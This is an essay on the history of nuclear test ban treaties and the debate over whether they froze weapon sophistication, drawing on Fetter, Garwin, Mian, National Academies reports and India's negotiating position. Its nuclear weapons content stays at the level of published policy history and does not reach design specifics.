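# Nuclear test bans as limits on weapon sophistication, and what they suggest for capping AI capability

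## What states already knew, and what each treaty banned

In a nuclear test ban, states agree not to set off nuclear explosions, or to set off only certain kinds. More than 2,000 test explosions have taken place since the first in July 1945 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2021). Designers use these tests to find out whether a new bomb works. Governments concluded four treaties restricting them between 1963 and 1996. The treaties did not require any state to give up weapons, but many supporters hoped that weapons would stop advancing once the tests stopped.

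Other arms control agreements limit how many weapons a state may hold, as New START did for the United States and Russia until it expired in February 2026. Under such a limit, a state may replace an old warhead with a better one as long as the total stays within the limit. A state bound only by a test ban may build as many copies as it likes of a bomb it already trusts, but it may not explode a new one to see whether it works. The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race*, a 2026 commentary from a Washington research institute, draws the same distinction between quantitative and qualitative instruments. A qualitative instrument limits how advanced a weapon or technology may become.

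Limits on weapon sophistication have to start from what states can already do. By 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had tested nuclear weapons, and physicists in many other countries understood the principles of the basic bomb. No treaty could undo that knowledge. The floor is the level of capability so widely held that an agreement cannot take it back. What a test ban can limit above that floor depends on which steps in weapon development require a nuclear explosion.

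### From the first fission bomb to the thermonuclear weapon

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting uranium or plutonium. The simplest type, the gun-type bomb, fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, and the two together sustain an explosive chain reaction. The United States destroyed Hiroshima with a bomb of this type on 6 August 1945 without having tested one. *A step toward what?*, a 2016 article by the physicist Zia Mian on what test bans can still achieve, describes how sure the designers were that it would work. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the weapon on a desert or a barren island before using it on Japan. In their appeal, they discussed at length what the world would think of the bomb but never raised the possibility that it might fail.

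South Africa later built a whole arsenal this way. It finished its first gun-type bomb in 1979 and its sixth in 1989, then dismantled them all. Its engineers relied on computer calculations and on trials that produced no nuclear yield. (Yield is the energy a nuclear explosion releases, stated as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is 1,000 tons.) According to Mian, these bombs were much smaller and lighter than the one the United States dropped on Hiroshima, so some improvement on the 1945 design was possible without a nuclear explosion.

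The gun method did not suit plutonium, so the Los Alamos laboratory abandoned plutonium gun designs in July 1944 and turned to implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the nuclear material inward. The designers were less certain of this method, so they tested it in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in the first nuclear explosion. An implosion bomb destroyed Nagasaki on 9 August. The Soviet Union's first test, in August 1949, was of the same type, and its designers were helped by documents from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos scientist who spied for the Soviet Union.

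Implosion needed a test in 1945, but experts later came to think that a newcomer could do without one. Fetter (1992), in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, reported general agreement that a state could design and build a first-generation bomb, and have high confidence in it, without an explosion. Computers and the available nuclear data had improved, and a lack of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium was what held most countries back. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reached a similar judgement in 2002. It added, as Mian notes, that a state might go well past the Nagasaki bomb without testing, though with somewhat less confidence, and build a plutonium weapon light enough for a fighter aircraft. The United States had carried out fourteen tests after 1945 before it tested its own bomb of that class in 1951. States could now use calculation and laboratory measurement for work that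 had once taken a series of explosions, so they could build more advanced weapons without testing than before.

These judgements are about what engineers can do, but a government might still want to test its bomb. Fetter asked whether Iraq's military leaders would have taken their scientists' word that an untested weapon would work. In his account, a state has more reason to check its calculations with a test if it is technically weaker or wants advanced weapons for fighting a war.

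A boosted weapon is a fission bomb made smaller and more efficient by a little fusion fuel. The smaller size matters because a missile can carry far less than a large bomber. It is less clear whether a state can build a boosted weapon without testing. Scheinman, an arms control scholar who wrote an introduction to the 1996 treaty, reports that some experts think a new nuclear state would have to test before it could make warheads small enough for missiles. Many reports say Israel has advanced weapons, though it has never openly tested. But in September 1979 American satellites picked up a signal over the South Atlantic that looked like a small nuclear explosion. A panel convened by the White House concluded that it probably was not one, while other experts, whom Fetter considers equally well informed, concluded the opposite. France may also have shared data from its first test with Israeli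 scientists. Because Israel may have had test data, its example cannot settle how far a state can get without any.

The last step is the thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off a larger, mostly fusion-driven one. The sources agree that states needed tests to take this step. In October 1949 a committee of senior American scientists under Robert Oppenheimer gave the project a better than even chance of success within five years and warned that it might take many tests. The committee opposed going ahead, partly because the new weapon would have no upper limit on its power. Some members argued that the United States should not even test one, since mankind would be better off without proof that it could work. The government overruled the committee. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952 and the Soviet Union followed in August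 1953, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists.

An American test at Bikini atoll in March 1954 showed how much designers still had to learn from explosions. They expected a yield of eight million tons of TNT and got about fifteen million, which no calculation available at the time had predicted. Mian concludes that without a single test, the world could still have had several nuclear powers and thousands of warheads, but probably no thermonuclear weapons.

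### What tests were for

The United States carried out 1,026 tests of its own and another 28 jointly with Britain, and by Mian's figures 890 of them were for weapon design and development. The military gave nearly every new missile or aircraft its own custom-made warhead, and each new warhead took at least half a dozen tests. Fetter thought this was mostly unnecessary, because nearly all the American systems of the two decades before 1992 could have carried warheads already in the stockpile. If he was right, much of the testing came more from a habit of custom design than from military need, and a ban would have sacrificed less military capability than the number of tests suggests.

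Some tests explored whether a new idea worked at all. The hydrogen bomb was the main example. A later one was the X-ray laser, a proposal to turn part of a nuclear explosion's energy into a beam that could destroy missiles in flight. Fetter saw no reasonable prospect that it would succeed. He also wrote that the nuclear powers other than the United States conducted their first tests as much to tell the world that they had the bomb as to check that it worked.

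Tests of weapon effects exposed ships, missiles, warheads and electronics to real nuclear explosions. The US Navy started the practice in July 1946 to show that the bomb had not made its fleet obsolete. Norris Bradbury, the head of Los Alamos, watched those explosions at Bikini and thought they added nothing to what was known about atomic bombs.

Safety was another purpose of testing. American nuclear weapons aboard aircraft were involved in about thirty accidents, most of them in the 1950s, and in roughly a quarter of these the weapon's conventional explosive went off. None produced an appreciable nuclear yield, but crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968 spread plutonium over wide areas. Designers later adopted a conventional explosive that a crash or a stray bullet will not detonate. Using it in an older warhead requires a redesign, which has to be tested.

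Finally, tests gave some assurance that stored weapons would still work. This reason was influential in political debate but accounted for few explosions. Fetter found that only one nuclear test had revealed an unsuspected problem in a stockpiled weapon. He also distinguished a warhead's reliability, meaning how well it performs, from officials' confidence in it. Without tests, officials may trust bad weapons or lose faith in good ones.

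### The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963

The Bikini explosion of 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and gave radiation sickness to its crew and the people of a nearby atoll. Radioactive rain from a Soviet test later fell on Japan. In April 1954 Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru asked for a standstill on all nuclear explosions, and over the following years the United Nations General Assembly passed a dozen resolutions on the subject. People feared that debris from the tests was building up everywhere and would cause genetic damage.

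The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed a complete ban for years but could not agree on how to police it. Underground explosions were the obstacle, because they could look like earthquakes on distant instruments. The United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, which the Soviet government saw as a cover for spying. It offered at most three visits a year, while the Americans would accept no fewer than seven. By July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had ruled out even one visit, and he proposed instead to ban tests only in the places where each side could already monitor the other from afar. The negotiators then finished the treaty in ten days.

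The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing state's borders. The text, reproduced in full in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, does not limit the number of underground tests, their yield or the kind of weapon tested. The ban covers "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests, because outsiders could not easily tell a peaceful explosion from a military one. The treaty has no expiry date, but a party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests.

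In the preamble, the three governments named general disarmament as their principal aim, promised to seek an end to all test explosions "for all time", and said they wanted to stop radioactive contamination. According to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, President Kennedy listed four benefits for the American public: easing international tension, ending fallout from atmospheric tests, helping to slow the spread of the bomb, and strengthening American security. He did not list limits on the sophistication of weapons. Limiting sophistication was mainly an aim of the complete ban, which the parties had failed to reach. Scheinman writes that states had called for such a ban for decades because they believed it would prevent the development of new and more powerful types of weapon.

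### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty and its companion

The 1963 treaty had still allowed underground tests. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which bars them from testing weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty text (FAS copy) sets 31 March 1976 as the starting date and obliges each side to keep the number of its tests "to a minimum", without giving a figure.

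Politics shaped the treaty at least as much as weapon science did. In *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev recalls that both governments wanted an agreement in time for President Nixon's visit to Moscow, to strengthen détente (the relaxation of tension between them). The delegations left the threshold blank in the text for Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to settle in person.

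The 150-kiloton limit still mattered militarily. Both countries had conducted many tests above it in the 1960s, and FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* connects the limit with fears of a first strike, for which an attacker would want powerful warheads of proven reliability. But a yield limit is a narrow restraint on weapon quality because it restricts only the force of the explosion. Designers could still test smaller, lighter or more efficient weapons below the limit. Because nobody can predict a yield exactly, the two sides also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

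A state could easily have evaded a ceiling on weapon tests by calling its larger explosions civil engineering. Both countries had considered civil uses for nuclear explosives, with proposals ranging from digging canals to generating electricity. The U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty* explains that a second agreement was needed because the technology of a peaceful nuclear explosive is essentially the same as that of a weapon. The treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, signed in May 1976, therefore applies the same 150-kiloton limit to any single explosion outside the weapon test sites. It allows a group of explosions to total up to 1,500 kilotons, but only if the other side can identify and measure each one. It does not count the development of new explosives as a peaceful purpose, so that work had to take place at the test sites under the weapon rules. The Ford Library's *Treaties on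 the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* records that the Ford administration held the 1974 treaty back from the Senate until the second was ready, because it considered the first incomplete on its own. Both governments announced in 1976 that they would observe the 150-kiloton limit, but the two treaties came into force only in December 1990, after new talks on verification.

### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996

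The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty removes the exceptions for underground tests and smaller yields. Each party promises not to set off a nuclear explosion of any size anywhere, whether it calls the explosion a weapon test or a peaceful one. During the negotiations, governments considered exempting very small tests but decided against it. China wanted to keep the option of peaceful explosions but eventually gave way in return for a clause that lets a later conference reconsider the matter by consensus. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996 but is still not in force because the United States, Russia, China and other nuclear-armed states refuse to ratify it (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

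The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The American negotiators thought a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause trouble. A government commentary, which survives as FAS's *Article I*, explains which activities they regarded as lawful. These include computer modelling, small laser fusion experiments, and subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. They also include designing, developing and producing nuclear weapons, replacing their parts, and modifying them, as long as nobody sets off a nuclear explosion. Even preparing for a test is lawful. Some negotiators had wanted to forbid preparations, but others found such a rule too hard to define and too costly to verify, and the United States wanted to remain able to resume testing if it withdrew.

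This is the only one of the four treaties in which governments stated the qualitative aim outright. In the preamble, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), they describe a halt to nuclear explosions as a way of constraining the "qualitative improvement" of these weapons and stopping work on advanced new types. Governments disagreed over how strong this wording should be and whether it binds anyone. The preamble also names disarmament and preventing the further spread of nuclear weapons as purposes, and mentions environmental protection.

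The operative articles ban explosions but not design work. They can therefore limit sophistication only indirectly, if designers lack the confidence to build a new weapon they cannot test, or their governments lack the confidence to deploy it. A country without the bomb could build an early fission design without testing it, so no test ban could keep those designs out of reach. The United States and the Soviet Union already had thermonuclear weapons in 1963, and they went on testing underground for decades before the comprehensive ban. Supporters and critics of test bans disagree about whether the bans held weapons near the level that states had reached when the bans began.

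## The case that test bans freeze weapon sophistication

Supporters of nuclear test bans argue that a ban stops governments from trusting new warheads. Laboratories can still design warheads, run calculations and simulations, and test parts, but they cannot show that the finished weapon works without a nuclear explosion. A military that already owns proven warheads has little reason to replace them with unproven ones. On this argument, the weapons in service stay about as advanced as they were when testing stopped.

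Fetter wrote in 1992, four years before the treaty, that nearly everyone agreed a comprehensive test ban would prevent new types of warhead, but that people disagreed about whether this would be good. The physicist Richard Garwin, a consultant to the Los Alamos laboratory, later set out the reasoning in detail in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* (1997). The paper addresses three technical questions about the treaty: whether the United States could keep trusting its existing weapons, how far the treaty would hold back new ones, and how much it would do to keep other states from getting the bomb.

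Committees of the US National Academies examined the same question in 2002 and 2012. The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, restated the argument in late 2025, after President Trump said the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons. Its paper *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) says that without test explosions a country "cannot confidently develop more advanced types of nuclear warheads".

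### Why militaries distrust an untested warhead

A typical American warhead has about 4,000 parts, and according to Garwin, engineers can check most of them without a nuclear explosion. They can set off the detonators, cut samples from the conventional explosive, and fly a missile with an inert warhead through every step up to the moment of firing. The nuclear components are the exception, because conventional explosives cannot produce the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion, and lasers can reproduce only some of them, on a tiny scale.

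Increasingly powerful computers fill part of this gap. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) reported that American designers had developed much of the stockpile on machines that performed ten million operations a second, while a personal computer in 2000 performed a billion. But a calculation is only as accurate as the physics behind it, and the Bikini explosion of 1954 was far more powerful than its designers had calculated. As Garwin put it, computation cannot make a weapon work if it would not have worked anyway. Fetter thought laboratories could maintain and rebuild an established design without tests, but needed tests to confirm their predictions about a design that went beyond anything they had built.

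The number of tests behind each warhead roughly measures how much proof militaries wanted. The United States typically used about six explosions to develop a new model, Garwin reports, while France reportedly used 22. This gap suggests that no fixed number of tests makes a warhead trustworthy and that each government set its own standard. Few other states could have met France's standard. The National Academy of Sciences counts 45 Chinese tests in all, enough for two models at the French rate. India and Pakistan each claim six, about as many as the United States used for one model.

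New warheads had faults even when laboratories could test them. According to Fetter, two-thirds of the problems that American laboratories used tests to correct in stockpiled weapons were design errors, and engineers found and resolved all of these within four years of first production. An old warhead is past that period, but a government that introduces a new one under a ban has to go through it again without nuclear explosions to find or correct the mistakes.

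This reasoning applies best to states that have a proven alternative. The 2002 committee considered a nuclear power that develops a new fission first stage for its thermonuclear weapons but cannot test it at full yield. Because such a state already has fully tested first stages that are powerful enough, the committee concluded that deploying the new one would add nothing to the state's capability and would lower its confidence in its stockpile. In a letter of January 1997, Garwin called it "irresponsible" to use improved scientific understanding to build new versions of weapons without testing them. He thought the same understanding could keep existing versions reliable for decades or even centuries. He was wary even of small changes, and his article warns against altering how factories shape the plutonium for an existing design, because nobody could test the result and the benefit would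 not be worth the risk.

### Garwin's ranking of untested weapons

Garwin also considered a state without nuclear weapons that builds some in secret and never tests them. He ranked the types by how far such a state could trust them, from most to least:

1. A gun-type bomb made with highly enriched uranium: reasonable confidence.
2. A first-generation implosion bomb, like the one that destroyed Nagasaki: harder to build, with somewhat less confidence.
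3. A bomb made with plutonium from spent reactor fuel: somewhat more difficulty and doubt.
4. A more advanced implosion bomb that needs less nuclear material: growing doubt.
5. A boosted weapon: still more doubt.
6. A two-stage thermonuclear weapon: very little confidence.

A new nuclear state usually has little uranium or plutonium and wants to make as many bombs from it as it can. Garwin pointed out that if it uses substantially less material in each bomb, it has to question whether any of them would work. The designs it can trust without testing are also awkward to deliver. A supporter of the treaty told a U.S. Senate hearing in the late 1990s that the Hiroshima bomb was so unwieldy that its crew had to dig a hole under the aircraft to load it.

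Experts agree more on the order of weapon types than on how much confidence each type deserves without testing. Garwin doubted that "real organizations of real people" would have much confidence in a stockpile of untested implosion weapons, whereas Fetter had expected high confidence in a first-generation bomb. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) came closer to Fetter. It found that a country with modest industry and no test experience could confidently build and deploy an unboosted fission weapon if it had enough nuclear material. If the report was right, countries can go further without testing than Garwin thought, and a test ban protects less. The Arms Control Association acknowledges that nobody knows exactly how far a new nuclear state could go without testing. There is little dispute about thermonuclear weapons. The 2012 report found that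 no newcomer could have confidence in a modern two-stage weapon without tests of several kilotons.

A state new to nuclear weapons does not have to repeat every step the older nuclear powers took. Garwin compared it to a country that wants modern telecommunications, which can start with transistors and never learn to make vacuum tubes. But he thought a state could not develop thermonuclear weapons without testing.

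### What each size of test makes possible

Governments can also limit the size of tests without banning them altogether. *The Effects of Nuclear Test-ban Regimes on Third-generation-weapon Innovation* (Fenstermacher 1990) estimates the lowest limit that would still let designers do each kind of weapons work. Dan Fenstermacher, a researcher at Princeton, was mainly interested in proposals such as the X-ray laser, but his estimates also cover ordinary weapons.

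| Largest test allowed | Work that becomes possible |
|---|---|
| No nuclear explosion | Inspecting and rebuilding existing warheads; designing a gun-type bomb |
| About 10 tons | Developing very small battlefield weapons |
| About 1 kiloton | Developing neutron warheads, which release more of their energy as radiation, and other small thermonuclear weapons |
| About 10 kilotons | Developing boosted weapons and new fission first stages for thermonuclear weapons; testing the reliability of stockpiled weapons |
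| 150 kilotons | Developing new weapons with yields of up to about a megaton (a million tons) |
| No limit, with tests above ground | Studying the full effects of an explosion, such as fallout |

A state under a 10-kiloton limit can do the work in the row for that limit and in every row above it, but the work in the rows below becomes extremely difficult or impossible. Lowering the limit therefore rules out the most advanced work first.

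The 150-kiloton limit restricted designers little, because they can apparently use tests of that size to certify much larger weapons. The American B-83 bomb, which Fenstermacher lists at 1.1 megatons, entered service in 1984, ten years after the two governments signed the treaty that set the limit. Fenstermacher also wrote that developing a new boosted first stage is probably possible with tests of around 1 kiloton and relatively easy with tests of 10. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, quotes the view of Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, that yields between 1 and 10 kilotons would be adequate for testing most new designs. If both men were right, lowering the limit from 150 kilotons to 10 would have restricted designers much less than lowering it further from 10 kilotons to 1.

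In the 1980s, American supporters of a lower limit aimed for about 1 kiloton. Theodore Taylor, a bomb designer, had warned in the Federation of American Scientists' *Third Generation Nuclear Weapons and the Nuclear Test Ban* that continued testing would lead to new and dangerous weapons. *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible* (Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel, 1987) proposed unlimited testing below 1 kiloton at a special site, plus an average of one test a year of up to 15 kilotons to check the stockpile. A new warhead took about six tests to develop, so a state that used its whole quota on one would have needed about six years, with no tests above 1 kiloton left for its older weapons.

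Three opponents, Miller, Brown and Nordyke, replied that it would be undesirable to lower the 150-kiloton limit at all, and that new test bans would draw attention away from negotiated cuts in both countries' arsenals. Lower limits still had support in Congress. Von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) describe a bipartisan amendment that included a small quota of 15-kiloton tests. The House also backed measures in 1986 and 1987 to withhold money for tests above 1 kiloton, but the Senate did not agree.

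Fenstermacher expected a low limit to become less effective as designers learned more. Designers need larger tests when they are exploring a new principle, and many of the exotic ideas of the 1980s might have taken years of research and dozens of explosions. Once they understand the principle and can make it work efficiently, small tests become more useful. He therefore thought that timing mattered more than perfect verification, and that the best time for a ban was while new weapons still looked remote or uninteresting.

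Fenstermacher also expected a 1-kiloton limit to undermine the technical, political and financial support that weapon development needs. Later events only partly confirmed this. In 1997 Garwin put the expected budget of the American programme for maintaining warheads without testing at about $4.5 billion a year. The laboratories kept their funding, and much of the programme was meant to preserve their ability to design new weapons if the ban ended.

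### The tested design range

A state that stops testing keeps the results of its past tests. The National Research Council's 2012 committee therefore concluded, as its main finding about new weapons, that the weapons a state can confidently deploy under a ban will stay within its tested design range. This range covers designs close enough to ones the state has already exploded for it to trust them untested. The committee judged that the nuclear powers could probably modify their weapons within this range without an explosion. Russia and China would probably need several tests of more than a kiloton each to deploy new types of strategic weapon outside it. The Arms Control Association extends this conclusion to the United States, Britain and France. It describes new warheads as "more difficult, although not impossible" to develop and field without tests.

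The range covers more than the exact warheads a state has exploded, and experts disagree about how much more. The 2012 committee thought Russia could almost certainly field new low-yield battlefield weapons based on its past designs. A National Academy of Sciences committee had been more doubtful ten years earlier. It wrote that Russia could not confidently develop new weapons without breaking the treaty, and that even a weapon of 10 to 100 tons, which might seem simple to design, would have an uncertain yield. Garwin thought a state could build new weapons within its existing experience but would not have full confidence in them. If the 2012 committee was right, a ban leaves designers room to adapt old weapons to new uses, so "freeze" is too strong a word for its effect within the range.

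The range also differs from country to country. The United States tested far more often than China, so American designers have many more results to build on. The 2002 committee expected that China could use further tests to make its warheads smaller and lighter, and that India and Pakistan could use them to perfect boosted and thermonuclear weapons. The Stimson Center argues that new tests would mainly help states with small stockpiles and little test data, and names China and North Korea. A ban keeps each state near the level its past tests reached, which preserves the lead of the states that tested most.

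A government that expects a ban can test the designs it will want later before the ban begins. Fetter suggested that the United States could develop three especially reliable strategic warheads, easy to rebuild and slow to deteriorate, and keep them in case the regular stockpile failed. France did something similar in its last test series in 1995, when it checked a "robust warhead" concept for use in future missiles.

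A state with more testing experience can learn more from a test of a given size. The National Research Council compared states with long test records to states with short ones or none. Without any nuclear explosion, an inexperienced state can develop a simple, bulky and inefficient fission weapon, and an experienced one can also gain limited insight into boosted designs. Explosions of less than a ton mostly give the inexperienced state practice, while the experienced one can use them to check the safety of its warheads, settle some questions about its stockpile and computer models, and confirm some unboosted designs.

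Larger tests help both groups, but experienced states can do more at each yield. With tests between 100 tons and 1 kiloton, an inexperienced state can work on better implosion designs, while an experienced one can prove a compact weapon of up to a kiloton. Between 1 and 10 kilotons, the inexperienced state can start developing boosted weapons and eventually develop small thermonuclear ones, while the experienced state can develop boosted weapons and fully test some small thermonuclear ones. With still larger tests, the inexperienced state can eventually develop full thermonuclear weapons, and the experienced state can try new configurations and advanced strategic concepts.

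Very small tests are therefore useful mainly to states that already know a great deal about nuclear weapons. A new nuclear state needs larger tests, which are harder to hide. The committee thought inexperienced states were the most likely to decide that even one test of several kilotons would strengthen their confidence.

### When a state would accept less confidence

The argument so far assumes that governments insist on high confidence in their weapons, as the United States did. But a state with no nuclear weapons must choose between an untested bomb and no bomb. The United States used an untested gun-type bomb in 1945, and South Africa built six. Fetter writes that Sweden reportedly designed a bomb in secret in the 1950s and had high confidence in it without a test.

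A state may also accept some doubt because a test would do it too much political or economic harm. No treaty barred Israel or Pakistan from testing underground, but Garwin observed in 1997 that neither had thought a test was in its interest. According to Fetter, an open Israeli test would have encouraged Arab states to seek the bomb and could have led to economic boycotts and the loss of American aid. Pakistan responded to a series of Indian tests in 1998 by conducting its own within weeks.

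How confident a state must be in a weapon depends on what the weapon is for. Fetter points out that deterrence depends on perception, so weapons deter if the other side's leaders believe they work, whether or not they would explode. An enemy who thought a bomb had only an even chance of working would still have to consider the risk of losing a city. But a planner who hopes to destroy the other side's missiles in a surprise attack needs nearly every warhead to perform as expected. A test ban should therefore hold back weapons for fighting a nuclear war more than weapons meant only to deter one.

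Some states have also managed with much less testing than the United States or France. The National Research Council noted that by 2012 India, Pakistan and perhaps North Korea had developed nuclear forces that mattered militarily in their regions with only a few tests. Six or 22 tests per model therefore looks more like the standard of wealthy states with large programmes than a technical minimum.

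The 2002 committee accepted that other countries might demand less confidence that their weapons will work than the United States does. But it said that these countries generally also have less technology for copying a design exactly, and that a substitute material or technique might make the weapon fail. A government that lowers its standards may deploy a weapon sooner, but the weapon is no more likely to work. Both committees accepted that a state could avoid this problem by obtaining a tested design from another country and relying on that country's tests.

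The established nuclear powers can always keep the warheads they have. They would have to reconsider only if they wanted something that no tested design could provide, and the American record gives little idea of how they would choose. While it was still testing, the United States assessed several advanced concepts that it never turned into weapons, mainly because there was no military requirement for them, according to the 2012 committee. So if these states field no radically new warheads under a ban, they may not want any, and the lack of tests may have little to do with it.

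Standards can also slip inside the laboratories. Many weapon designers of the early 1990s said they would be less sure of themselves without tests. Fetter suspected they might instead grow more confident in their theories, because no experimental results would prove them wrong, especially if the colleagues who cared most about experimental proof left. Officials might then approve designs further and further from anything their country had exploded, believing they were still within its experience. Without a nuclear test, they might never find out that they had gone too far.

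## The case that weapons kept improving anyway

Many critics of the 1996 treaty wanted a stronger one. They accept that designers once needed explosions to make large advances, but they think governments banned the explosions too late and left the laboratories free to improve weapons by other means.

### Mian's argument

Mian set out this case in 2016, when the treaty was twenty years old. He argues that the treaty does not prevent states from building a first bomb, because they can build a simple one without testing it. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than 1,700 tests between them, while Pakistan declares only six, yet Mian finds that the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Pakistan all expect to keep developing warheads without testing. He thinks the nuclear powers had the same expectation when they agreed to the treaty. He therefore questions the treaty's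 purpose and concludes that it "might not significantly constrain nuclear-weapons development for any state".

Mian also doubts that military need drives the work. He cites Herbert York, the first director of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. York recalled that after the Bikini tests of 1946 the designers wanted to try bombs of other sizes and yields, while the armed services had trouble imagining uses for them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista described a similar pattern, in which American scientists first proposed a weapon and then found supporters in the military, Congress and the administration. In the Soviet Union the push more often came from the top, in response to weapons built abroad. If this is right, a ban that leaves American laboratories staffed and funded also keeps the people who think up new weapons in their jobs.

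Most of the evidence about established powers is what their governments and weapons officials say they can do. They have reason to sound confident, since an arsenal deters only if others believe it works. Mian has to infer Pakistan's new warheads from its new missiles, some of which are much slimmer than the older ones. A slimmer missile suggests that the warhead has changed, but does not show that the new one would work.

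The two sides disagree partly over what counts as a "new" weapon. The National Research Council's 2012 committee had already accepted that states could modify weapons within the range of designs they had tested, and Mian describes Pakistan's warheads as possible modifications of tested designs. He counts such modifications as development that the treaty failed to stop, while the treaty's supporters see them as the limited work that remains possible under a ban. Both sides agree that states needed tests to develop the hydrogen bomb, so a ban agreed early enough could have mattered far more.

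### The missed chance of 1949

Oppenheimer's General Advisory Committee advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb in October 1949, two months after the first Soviet test. The US Atomic Energy Commission had asked for its advice, and none of the eight members who met endorsed such an effort. The committee's report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) explains why testing was so important to the decision. Theoretical work could help but could not be decisive, and only an actual test would add much confidence that a given design worked. A ban on testing this one weapon would probably have kept it out of every arsenal for as long as states obeyed it.

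The advisers disagreed about how to renounce the bomb. Six, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment. They wrote that nobody should ever produce it, and they opposed any demonstration of it "until the present climate of world opinion changes". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to pledge with it not to develop such weapons. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because existing instruments would probably detect another power's test. Their proposal was close to a test ban for a single type of weapon, fourteen years before the first test ban treaty.

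The committee strongly favoured work on boosted weapons, provided that tests planned for 1951 went well, and it wanted more effort on atomic weapons for the battlefield. Even if the government had taken its advice, fission weapons would have kept improving.

The Atomic Energy Commission's five commissioners split three to two against building the hydrogen bomb at that time. Their memorandum to President Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), warned that Soviet scientists knew the ideas and could probably build the weapon about as fast as the Americans. Gordon Dean, one of the two in the minority, argued that renouncing it would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and might shake Western Europe's confidence. He wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about controls and to go ahead if that failed. The six advisers thought the existing atomic bombs would be an adequate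 reprisal if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb. Henry Smyth, a commissioner in the majority, added that a decision not to build could be reversed more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb. York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, later judged that the advisers had been basically correct. Mian thinks an American refusal would have removed a major reason for the decades of testing that followed, and that other states might have held back too. He relies on a Soviet insider's history, which says American thermonuclear tests did much to drive the Soviet programme. But that does not show that the Soviet government would have stopped if the Americans had. Dean's worry was reasonable given what anyone knew in 1949.

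A test ban that took hold in 1949 would have held arsenals to fission weapons. By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, and by 1996 all five recognised nuclear powers had tested them, so later bans could at best hold arsenals at a level that included them. Critics who raise this objection accept the supporters' account of how a test ban works, but they complain that governments used the method only after the most important step had been taken. The chance to use it sooner was short, because the United States exploded its first hydrogen device three years after the committee met.

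Critics still raise both objections. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, lists them among the points in dispute at the end of the 1996 negotiations. One was that simulation and subcritical experiments would let states keep improving their weapons, and the other was that the treaty cemented the level of development each nuclear power had reached. The two objections are hard to reconcile unless the improvements are small and leave each state near its old level.

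### India's objection to laboratory work

India had asked for a halt to nuclear testing in 1954 and entered the 1994 negotiations as a supporter of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT). Mistry (1998), in *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, traces how India's position hardened after May 1995, when governments extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. That 1968 treaty, which India had not joined, recognises only five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members not to acquire the bomb. Ghose, in *Negotiating the CTBT*, quotes the Indian foreign minister's complaint in October 1995 that nobody had ever honoured the bargain India first proposed, under which states without the bomb would not seek it and states with it would not refine their weapons or add to them.

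Arundhati Ghose was India's chief negotiator at the Conference on Disarmament, the body in Geneva that drafted the test ban. In January 1996 she asked for a treaty with no loophole for refining weapons, by explosions or other means, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament Conference Hears Further Calls for Rapid Conclusion of Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). India also said that the 1963 treaty had driven testing underground, and warned that the new one should not drive it into laboratories.

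Ghose gave the fullest version of the argument on 20 August, in a speech printed in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1996). She said a ban on explosions would still allow subcritical experiments, computer simulation that draws on data from past tests, and lasers, and that the nuclear powers would use these to produce a fourth generation of weapons. A truly comprehensive treaty, she argued, "should have fossilized the technology of nuclear weapons".

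Her point about past data is the strongest part of this argument. A simulation is more useful to a country that can check it against hundreds of explosions than to one that has carried out a single test, as India had by then. The National Research Council later found the same inequality between experienced and inexperienced states. Her prediction of a fourth generation of weapons is more doubtful, because the Council also thought that states could not confidently deploy weapons very different from those they had tested.

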